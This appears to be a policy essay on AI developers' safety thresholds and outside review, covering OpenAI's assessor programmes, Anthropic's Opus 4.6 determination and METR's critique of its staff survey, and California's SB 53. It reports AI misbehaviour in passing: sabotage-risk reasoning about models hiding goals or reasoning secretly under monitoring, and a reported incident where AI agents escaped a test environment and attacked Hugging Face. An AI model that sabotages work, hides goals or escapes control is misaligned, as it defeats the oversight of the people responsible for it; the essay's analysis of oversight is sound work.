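The programme is still a useful trial of how much access a company will give. Transluce will see the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

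Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same criticism more sharply in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Staff conversations matter because an engineer can mention a test that nobody wrote up, while a reviewer reading documents mostly finds answers to questions they already knew to ask.

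By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of reducing the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access and pointed out that discussions were continuing. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine.

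Outsiders cannot tell who is right, partly because OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and training checkpoints for the first stage without specifying how many. A company could satisfy that promise by providing very little, just as it could satisfy a vague threshold. Developers and reviewers should therefore list the models, records and staff that a review covers before it begins.

### Whether the review comes in time

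Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before the board and the Trust receive it. Outside reviewers get it within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Suppose a report covers the models in use on 1 March, and Anthropic publishes it and sends it to the board on 31 March, the last day the policy allows for publication. The reviewers could receive it as late as 7 April and publish their comments on 7 May, more than two months after 1 March, when the company might already be using a better model.

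Anthropic is trying to move towards having reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and it may require this later. That would be a clear improvement, although the two executives might already have decided by then.

Even a review just before public release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before anyone else can use it. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a tester who sees only the finished model cannot examine these. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it does embedded evaluations. But the argument is particularly strong for automated research, because a model can speed up a company's research for months without going on sale.

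A company could reasonably object that waiting for outside review before every internal use of a model would be very slow. The reviewer can shorten the wait by approving the tests, the cut-offs and the interpretation of the threshold in advance. It then only has to check the results and any departures from the plan, which might take days instead of a month.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic lets reviewers publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information such as a model's size or cost. It also asks them to assess whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements. Readers who cannot see a redacted figure would at least know whether a reviewer thought it important.

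OpenAI keeps more control. Apollo and Transluce will write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to discuss its own limits as an essential part of the deal.

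The rule about conversations is more of a problem. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo about a worrying test result that the company left out of a report. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo cannot find the record, Apollo can only tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm the kind of evidence that is hardest to find in documents.

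Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above the company's management will see them. This arrangement would work badly for a threshold on automated research, because the models that matter most may be internal ones.

Developers also want time to act before a reviewer publishes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix what the assessors find. Waiting makes sense when the finding is a hole in a safeguard, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. It makes much less sense when the reviewer and developer disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because publishing the disagreement seldom helps an attacker,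 and a delay lets the developer release the model in the meantime.

### When the reviewer disagrees

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Anthropic asks its reviewers to identify any key claims they disagree with and to recommend ways of reducing the risk, but it does not promise to reply or to reconsider. About once a year, another outside party will check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. That party could confirm that Anthropic had asked for a review, but would not judge whether the company should have listened to the reviewers.

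A published disagreement can still embarrass a company, and METR's reviews gave outsiders much of the evidence they needed to challenge Anthropic's August finding. But Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest audits. Equivalently, an AI developer would treat a model as over the threshold if a reviewer gave good reasons to think so, at least until the board had considered those reasons and published an answer.

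Outside reviewers also make mistakes, and those who work for safety organisations may lean towards finding danger because it makes their work more important. Suppose three reviewers each object to 80% of the models that have crossed a threshold and, wrongly, to 20% of those that have not. If one objection is enough to hold up a model, they will catch 99% of the models that have crossed the threshold but also hold up 49% of those that have not. If it takes two objections, they will catch 90% and wrongly hold up 10%. The second rule looks better for most purposes, though both sets of figures are too optimistic if the reviewers read the same documents and make the same mistakes.

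Giving reviewers this much power would also give developers more reason to choose lenient ones. A developer has little reason to care who its reviewers are if it can ignore their findings, but a strong one if two objections can delay a product. Anthropic's present arrangement, in which the company proposes reviewers and the Trust approves them, may be good enough for advisory reviews. If reviewers could delay a release, someone other than the developer would have to choose them.

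## A worked case: Claude Opus 4.6 and the automated research threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after deciding that the model could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher. This judgment is unusually easy to follow because Anthropic published much of its evidence and METR later saw some of the rest. The conclusion was probably right, but the evidence for it was thin.

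### What Anthropic had to show

The threshold then in force, from version 2.2 of the policy, was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic had to produce "strong evidence" that a model lacked the necessary skills, or else treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Crossing the threshold would not have been very burdensome this time, because it required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and an affirmative case about the risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic therefore had less reason than usual to prefer one answer, although announcing that its product could replace its own researchers would have drawn a lot of attention.

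Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, describes how the company decided. The testing teams summarised their findings in a report, and a separate internal team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic had set cut-offs for its automated tests beforehand, though these could only rule the threshold out. These are some of the results.

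| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up low-level machine-learning code | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with experimental software |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language (complex cases) | 90% correct | 65.8% |
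| Fixing 45 software bugs that take a person over an hour | More than 22.5 fixed | 21.2 |

The previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604 on the research projects, so that cut-off no longer ruled anything out. Anthropic had no harder test ready to replace it.

The model fell just short on the bug-fixing test, part of the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic still assessed the research threshold in full, though a company looking for an excuse could have used this result to rule it out.

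The most worrying result was on low-level code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. The model exceeded that speedup with experimental software around it, but did less than half as well with the standard software. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools might be limiting the model more than the model's own abilities were. It called its case for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model, and admitted that it was unclear how much margin remained.

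Anthropic did have some contrary evidence. When it looked at how its staff used the model, it found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. This is probably better evidence than any of the tests, but the company did not publish how many tasks there were or what they involved.

### Sixteen members of staff

The finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to tools and supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own area. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model already was one.

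Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either become more pessimistic on reflection or been thinking of an easier or different threshold. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

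Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would matter. It said only that it would expect a model past the threshold to receive many, from most or all of its research areas. Five out of 16 is arguably not "many", so Anthropic might have reached the same finding from the original answers, but without a set number nobody can tell. Five positive answers would also have been hard to interpret, because a sample this small is consistent with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of the staff holding that view.

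Requiring "most or all" research areas was also a rather narrow reading of the threshold. An entry-level researcher works in one area, so a model that could replace that person would arguably meet the policy's wording even if it was much less useful in other areas.

The choice of respondents may also have affected the results. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, while this one deliberately included staff from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is easy to automate, but conceded that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. Both points are fair, and Anthropic could have surveyed the two groups separately and reported both results. The new group was less impressed than earlier ones, though its median respondent still thought the model had doubled their productivity.

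### What "unlikely" could hide

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result. The result would have been the same if they had all put the chance at 1%.

These two groups would be describing very different models. If a company released three models in a row because each was estimated to have only a 40% chance of having crossed the threshold, and the estimates were accurate and independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one had crossed it. The policy required strong evidence that the model fell short, but the question on the form was only whether it more likely than not did. This lowered the standard of proof without anyone amending the policy.

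Anthropic soon used the survey again in its first Risk Report, which applied the much higher threshold of version 3.0 and rated the risk from automated research "very low". Part of the argument was sound, since a model that cannot replace the most junior researchers cannot replace all of them. But Anthropic now summarized the survey more briefly and more confidently. It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and left out the original split and the follow-up, although it referred readers to the system card. The statement was also wrong, because one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly answered the question.

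### METR's objections

METR learned this because Anthropic gave it unpublished material, including the survey questions and details of the follow-up. The review began on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. It published both versions on 8 May. One covered the Risk Report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

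METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades each objection by importance. METR called the answer scale a significant problem because the answers to the key question were consistent with any probability from 0% to 50%. Its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity also made it sceptical that employees could estimate such things accurately. It particularly doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge what it might do with much better software.

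METR considered the wording of the form a smaller problem. The title and opening told staff that the survey would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. The key question sat in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. METR also thought 16 responses were too few, but classed this as minor.

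The follow-up got the same mild grade. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and those people might have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had received only summaries of the conversations.

This seems too lenient, because one-sided checking distorts the result even if no one feels pressured. Suppose 10 out of 20 employees really think a model is past the threshold, and two people on each side tick the wrong box. The form still shows 10 positive answers. If the company checks only those 10, it will find two mistakes and lower the count to eight, but it will miss the two people who wrongly ticked "unlikely".

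Two of METR's objections were about what even a perfectly run survey could prove. The first was that AI could dramatically speed up research without replacing researchers entirely, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. The second was that Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields, though METR thought the assumption was probably correct.

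METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey. It suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that, after the follow-up, the other 15 had put the chance below 50%. It also expected Anthropic to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software. The Risk Report had omitted the word "modest", which made the staff seem to have ruled out more than they had.

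During the pilot, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication and a right to redact sensitive information. It used neither, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never come out. METR said that in future it wanted Anthropic to have only the right to redact.

### The report Anthropic wrote anyway

Anthropic had been fairly open about the weakness of its evidence. It published the 11–3–2 split in the system card, said it was in a "gray zone", and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold.

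On 10 February, Anthropic admitted that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. The same day, it published its *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examines whether the model might tamper with an organisation's work or decisions in a way that leads to catastrophe. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such an affirmative case for every frontier model more capable than that one, so that it would not have to depend on difficult judgments about whether each had crossed the threshold.

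The report concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". It argues that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals, that the company's checks found no such goals, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them. It also argues that ambitious sabotage would be very difficult under the company's monitoring because the model has limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans.

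This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain threshold. With ASL-3 security already in place, Anthropic had now taken both of the main steps required if the model crossed the threshold, so determining whether it had done so mattered much less. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead based on an employee survey, but thought it had released the model with the right level of safeguards and that other developers' systems were worse.

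The survey still mattered to the new report, which relied partly on limits to what the model could do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) identifies a small staff survey as the main evidence for those limits. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but METR (2026) said in its summary of 12 March that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

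### The same case with better safeguards

The table applies four of the devices against drift to this case. "Exposed" means that the device revealed the fault in 2026. The other entries are judgments about what the device would have done.

| Fault | Clearer wording | Plan registered in advance | Published reasons | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had said how many research areas counted | Would prevent | Would prevent | Exposed | Could expose |
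| "Unlikely" covered everything from 0% to 50% | Would miss | Would prevent if an expert checked the form | Partly exposed | Exposed |
| The form's wording was leading | Would miss | Would prevent if an expert checked the form | Missed | Exposed |
| Anthropic rechecked only the worrying answers | Would miss | Would prevent | Exposed | Exposed |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Would miss | Would prevent if someone checked the answers | Missed | Exposed |
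| Partial automation could also be dangerous | Would prevent | Would miss | Missed | Exposed |
| Staff may be poor judges of the model | Would miss | Would miss | Missed | Exposed |

Clearer wording would have helped the least, because Anthropic could have used the same flawed form to assess the model against even a perfectly worded threshold. Still, Anthropic could have specified how many research areas a model had to cover and how much supporting software it could have. The later threshold counts dramatic acceleration as well as full replacement, which answers one of METR's objections.

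A registered plan would have changed more. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to ask each person for a percentage, to treat the model as over the threshold if at least three of the 16 gave 25% or more, to count a missing answer as a positive one, and to recheck equal numbers of worrying and reassuring answers. On the first set of answers, five people would have met the 25% mark, putting the model over the threshold. If the follow-up then changed their minds, Anthropic could have said so, but it would have had to report both results. A plan that required a majority of positive answers would have put the model below the threshold from the start, but critics could have objected to that rule before anyone knew the result.

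But if Anthropic had registered the form it used, the unanimous "unlikely" would have looked even more convincing. Someone with survey experience would have needed to read the form first, and would probably have noticed the missing low percentages within minutes.

In one trial described in the same system card, experts used the model to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and Anthropic counted the critical mistakes in their plans. It had previously registered that an average below 4.5 mistakes out of a possible 18 would be an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered this cut-off to 1.8, so a model had to be considerably more helpful to trigger the warning. The change suited the company, but because the original cut-off was registered, readers can see that it didn't affect the outcome. People using Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical mistakes, which was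 too many to trigger the warning under either cut-off.

Publishing reasons worked better in the system card than in the Risk Report. The card disclosed the five awkward answers, the follow-up and the lack of a fixed cut-off, and it said that the question was about a probability of over 50%. It did not indicate that someone had never answered. Anthropic could have exposed nearly every fault in the survey by publishing the blank form and 16 anonymous rows showing answers before and after the follow-up. Neither seems likely to have helped an attacker or a competitor.

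Outside review found the most, but it came late. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR also had evidence from months of public use, which nobody had when Anthropic made its determination. Without that evidence, METR says, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have classed some of the problems as critical. A reviewer in February could well have concluded that nobody could rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and version 2.2 would then have required Anthropic to act as though it had. The current rules remove the veto, but would not automatically have required this review.

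None of these devices would have made the 16 employees better judges of the model. METR recommended a larger sample, a lowest option of under 1%, and more use of direct measurements, such as how quickly algorithms are improving and how much the company spends on research. It had also complained in March that Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. Anthropic could have asked the 16 to predict which of their next 20 research tasks the model would complete without help, and within a few weeks it would have had some idea of how accurate their judgments were.

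## California's SB 53: the duty to follow and report on a published framework

Anthropic chose to publish the results of its staff survey and to show METR more of the evidence. Since January 2026, California has legally required some disclosure of this kind. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The developer still decides what the framework contains, including its capability thresholds and their wording.

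According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), AI companies design their own safety practices under this approach because they have much of the technical expertise. They disclose the evidence for those practices, and government bodies check their claims.

### Who has to comply, and with what

SB 53 applies to general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ in later reinforcement learning would be covered. The duty to have a framework applies only to companies that have trained, or begun training, such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue (including affiliates) in the previous calendar year.

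The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One is defining and assessing the thresholds used to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include safeguards, the use of third parties and the risks from models the company uses internally. The law also sets deadlines for several duties.

| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year | The public, if the company changes it |
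| Publish a material change and a justification for it | Within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | Before or at release | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |

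The transparency report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that used no such evaluators can comply by saying so.

The summaries on internal use can cover models that nobody outside the company can use yet. But the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and the public cannot get them through a records request. An official might spot a doubtful determination in a summary, but outside experts could not.

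SB 53's redaction rules are stricter than Anthropic's own. A company may redact its published documents only to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could check whether a redacted figure was a trade secret.

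SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

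The definition excludes the risk from information only if people can already get that information in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore cannot dismiss a risk by arguing that a rival's chatbot gives out the same instructions. Many company thresholds leave open whether the baseline includes other AI models.

### An enforceable promise that the company writes

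Under SB 53, a company that promises to test each model on 100 tasks and uses only 60 risks a penalty. This is an improvement on a voluntary policy, which a company could break and risk only embarrassment. But a company that promised "appropriate" testing and used 60 tasks has probably complied.

SB 53 may therefore reward vague drafting. It requires companies to describe how they define their thresholds, but sets no minimum level of detail or danger. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. If the state accepts very general frameworks in the first few years, companies that wrote precise ones will have taken on more legal risk than their competitors for no legal benefit.

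A vague threshold carries some risk for the company too, because a judge might read it more strictly than the company did. A company can reduce that risk by making the threshold depend on its own decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the research threshold is met "if we determine" that the conditions hold. If a binding framework used those words, the company could argue that, whatever the evidence, it had complied as long as it had not determined that the conditions held.

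SB 53 requires a company to publish its reasons when it rewrites a threshold, but not when it keeps the text and quietly reads it more narrowly. California could close this gap by treating a change in how a company reads a threshold as a material modification.

The 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing an amendment may be too long. A company could apparently loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new wording on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. A court might reject this, since the law requires a company to comply with a framework that it publishes. Anthropic's own rule is clearer because it requires the company to publish a new version of its policy by the day that version takes effect.

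By January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed updates to SB 53's definitions of the models and companies it covers. The department must consider how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result. No similar requirement applies to the thresholds that companies write.

### Proving that a reading was wrong

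Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Such a case could arise from the hypothetical experiment in which 18 of 60 people produced a workable weapons plan with a model and 10 of 60 did so with a search engine. The company decides that "significantly help" means at least doubling the number who succeed. The ratio is 1.8, so the company releases the model without extra safeguards.

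The Attorney General would have to show that the threshold covered this model, that the framework required the safeguards, and that the company did not have them. If the framework had set the threshold at a ratio of 1.5 in the company's trial, the Attorney General could prove most of the case with the trial report. If the framework said only "significantly help", the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that an 80% increase in successful attackers is significant.

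The company's experts could answer that the trial was small and that the true ratio might be as low as 0.9. Before release, this uncertainty was a reason for caution, because the true ratio might also have been 3.6. In court it would help the company, because the side that brings a civil case normally has to prove that its claims are more likely true than not. A framework can avoid this by requiring the safeguards unless the company shows that the model is safely below the threshold. The Attorney General would then only have to prove that the company had not shown this.

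It is also unclear how a court would treat an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which here would be the company, but they are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53 directs courts to interpret the law itself broadly enough to achieve its purposes, but gives no such direction for the frameworks companies write under it.

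A company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A good-faith test alone would miss many self-serving readings, because people often believe their own. The reasonableness requirement is therefore more important, but a vague threshold has many reasonable readings.

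This exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misread its threshold could still owe a penalty for failing to comply with its framework, though perhaps a smaller one, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

The earlier devices would make such a case much easier. If the company had recorded before the trial that it would treat a ratio of 1.5 as significant, it would struggle to defend switching to two later. Its published reasons would show which reading it had adopted, and an outside reviewer might already have objected. SB 53 requires none of these devices in any detail, so they help the Attorney General only if the company has adopted them voluntarily.

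The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the smallest that the framework duty covers, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If extra safeguards would delay a product by a month, the penalty alone is a weak reason to wait. But SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, and several together could cost a company more than $1 million. For most companies, the publicity and the documents disclosed in court would probably matter more than the fine.

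### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under the law came within weeks, over the meaning of a company's own words. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its published framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

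OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said a model needs these safeguards only if it poses high cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so did not need the safeguards. It told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

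Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This criticism is fair, because SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to amend the framework a week earlier and explain why. Readers could then have judged the new wording before OpenAI applied it to a particular model. If the original text did require the safeguards, the explanation in the safety report changed the framework's substance, and OpenAI should also have published a modified framework.

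OpenAI's reading also left open whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

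OpenAI seems to have used different standards of proof for the two conditions. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report, the company wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it treated the model as High anyway. For autonomy, it treated the model as below the threshold because tests had not shown that it was above. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. In OpenAI's defence, its experts considered the question and thought the model lacked the ability, which is better evidence than a missing test result.

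To win a case, the Attorney General could try to prove that the framework required the safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk. That would mostly be an argument about the text. OpenAI's admission of ambiguity would weaken any claim that its reading was the only possible one, but it would also make that reading look more reasonable. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the Attorney General would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which even OpenAI could not measure properly.

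The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Apparently no court or regulator has since ruled on the complaint. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of breaking it.

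### Which of Anthropic's documents binds it?

Anthropic covers its legal duties in a compliance framework separate from its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while the compliance framework uses the statutory definition. This separation makes it less clear which promises the Attorney General can enforce.

SB 53 most naturally binds Anthropic only to its compliance framework, which the company published to satisfy the law, and not to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. An enforcer could argue that the policy is also binding, because SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The policy fits that description fairly well, and the enforcer could say that a company cannot exempt a document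 from the law by calling it voluntary. A court might reply that the law refers to a single framework and that Anthropic has designated one.

Suppose Anthropic skipped an outside review that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires but its compliance framework does not. On the narrower view, it would not have violated its framework. It could still be liable if it claimed to have done the review, for example in a Risk Report, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

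The two documents may also cover different dangers. The statutory definition covers weapons, loss of control, and unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, but does not mention AI that speeds up AI research. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. SB 53 covers that danger only indirectly, if faster progress makes one of the listed disasters more likely. Singer and colleagues think California still has to respond to AI that fully automates its own development.

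Companies have good reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from the binding framework. They can set more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy if missing one does not expose them to a lawsuit, and they may also be franker there about their failures. But companies could put their precise promises in the voluntary document and their vague ones in the binding one, and the public would read the first and assume that the law enforced it. Anthropic and other companies could easily prevent this misunderstanding by marking which commitments in each document they accept as binding under SB 53.

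### Employees who see a bad reading

An employee may be the only person who knows that a company chose the more convenient of two readings of a threshold. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report violations of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter.

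SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the evaluation team would probably qualify, but a product engineer who came across a worrying result might not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Employees who don't qualify keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

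The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The list does not include journalists or outside reviewers such as METR. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, so a vague threshold also makes reporting riskier. Someone who thinks the company misread "significantly help" cannot be sure that a court would agree.

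SB 53's rules on retaliation shift the burden of proof to the company, and lawmakers could do something similar for thresholds. Under the retaliation rules, once an employee shows that reporting was probably a factor in, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. For thresholds, if the Attorney General showed that a reasonable reader could think a model had crossed one, the company would have to justify its decision that the model had not. Companies would have a strong reason to write clear thresholds, because ambiguity would count against them.

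### Enforcement so far

The largest test of California's powers so far came in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Calvin thought the model involved appeared to meet OpenAI's criteria for "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and Johnston agreed, on a plain reading. OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards at that level before development can continue. If Calvin and Johnston were right, continuing to develop the model without those safeguards would have breached SB 53.

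The law's duty to report incidents did not help much. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A company must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is itself a vague threshold.

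OpenAI then asked that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), it demanded evidence from OpenAI in late September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

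The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 addresses very similar wrongs, but the complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. One likely reason is that the Attorney General wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, while SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework.

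The suit also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He also says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. But if a state with subpoena powers struggles to get records of incidents the company has acknowledged, it may find it even harder to get records of the internal discussions in which a company settled on a convenient reading.

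Private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53, so they have also turned to other laws. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models.

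### New York and federal pre-emption

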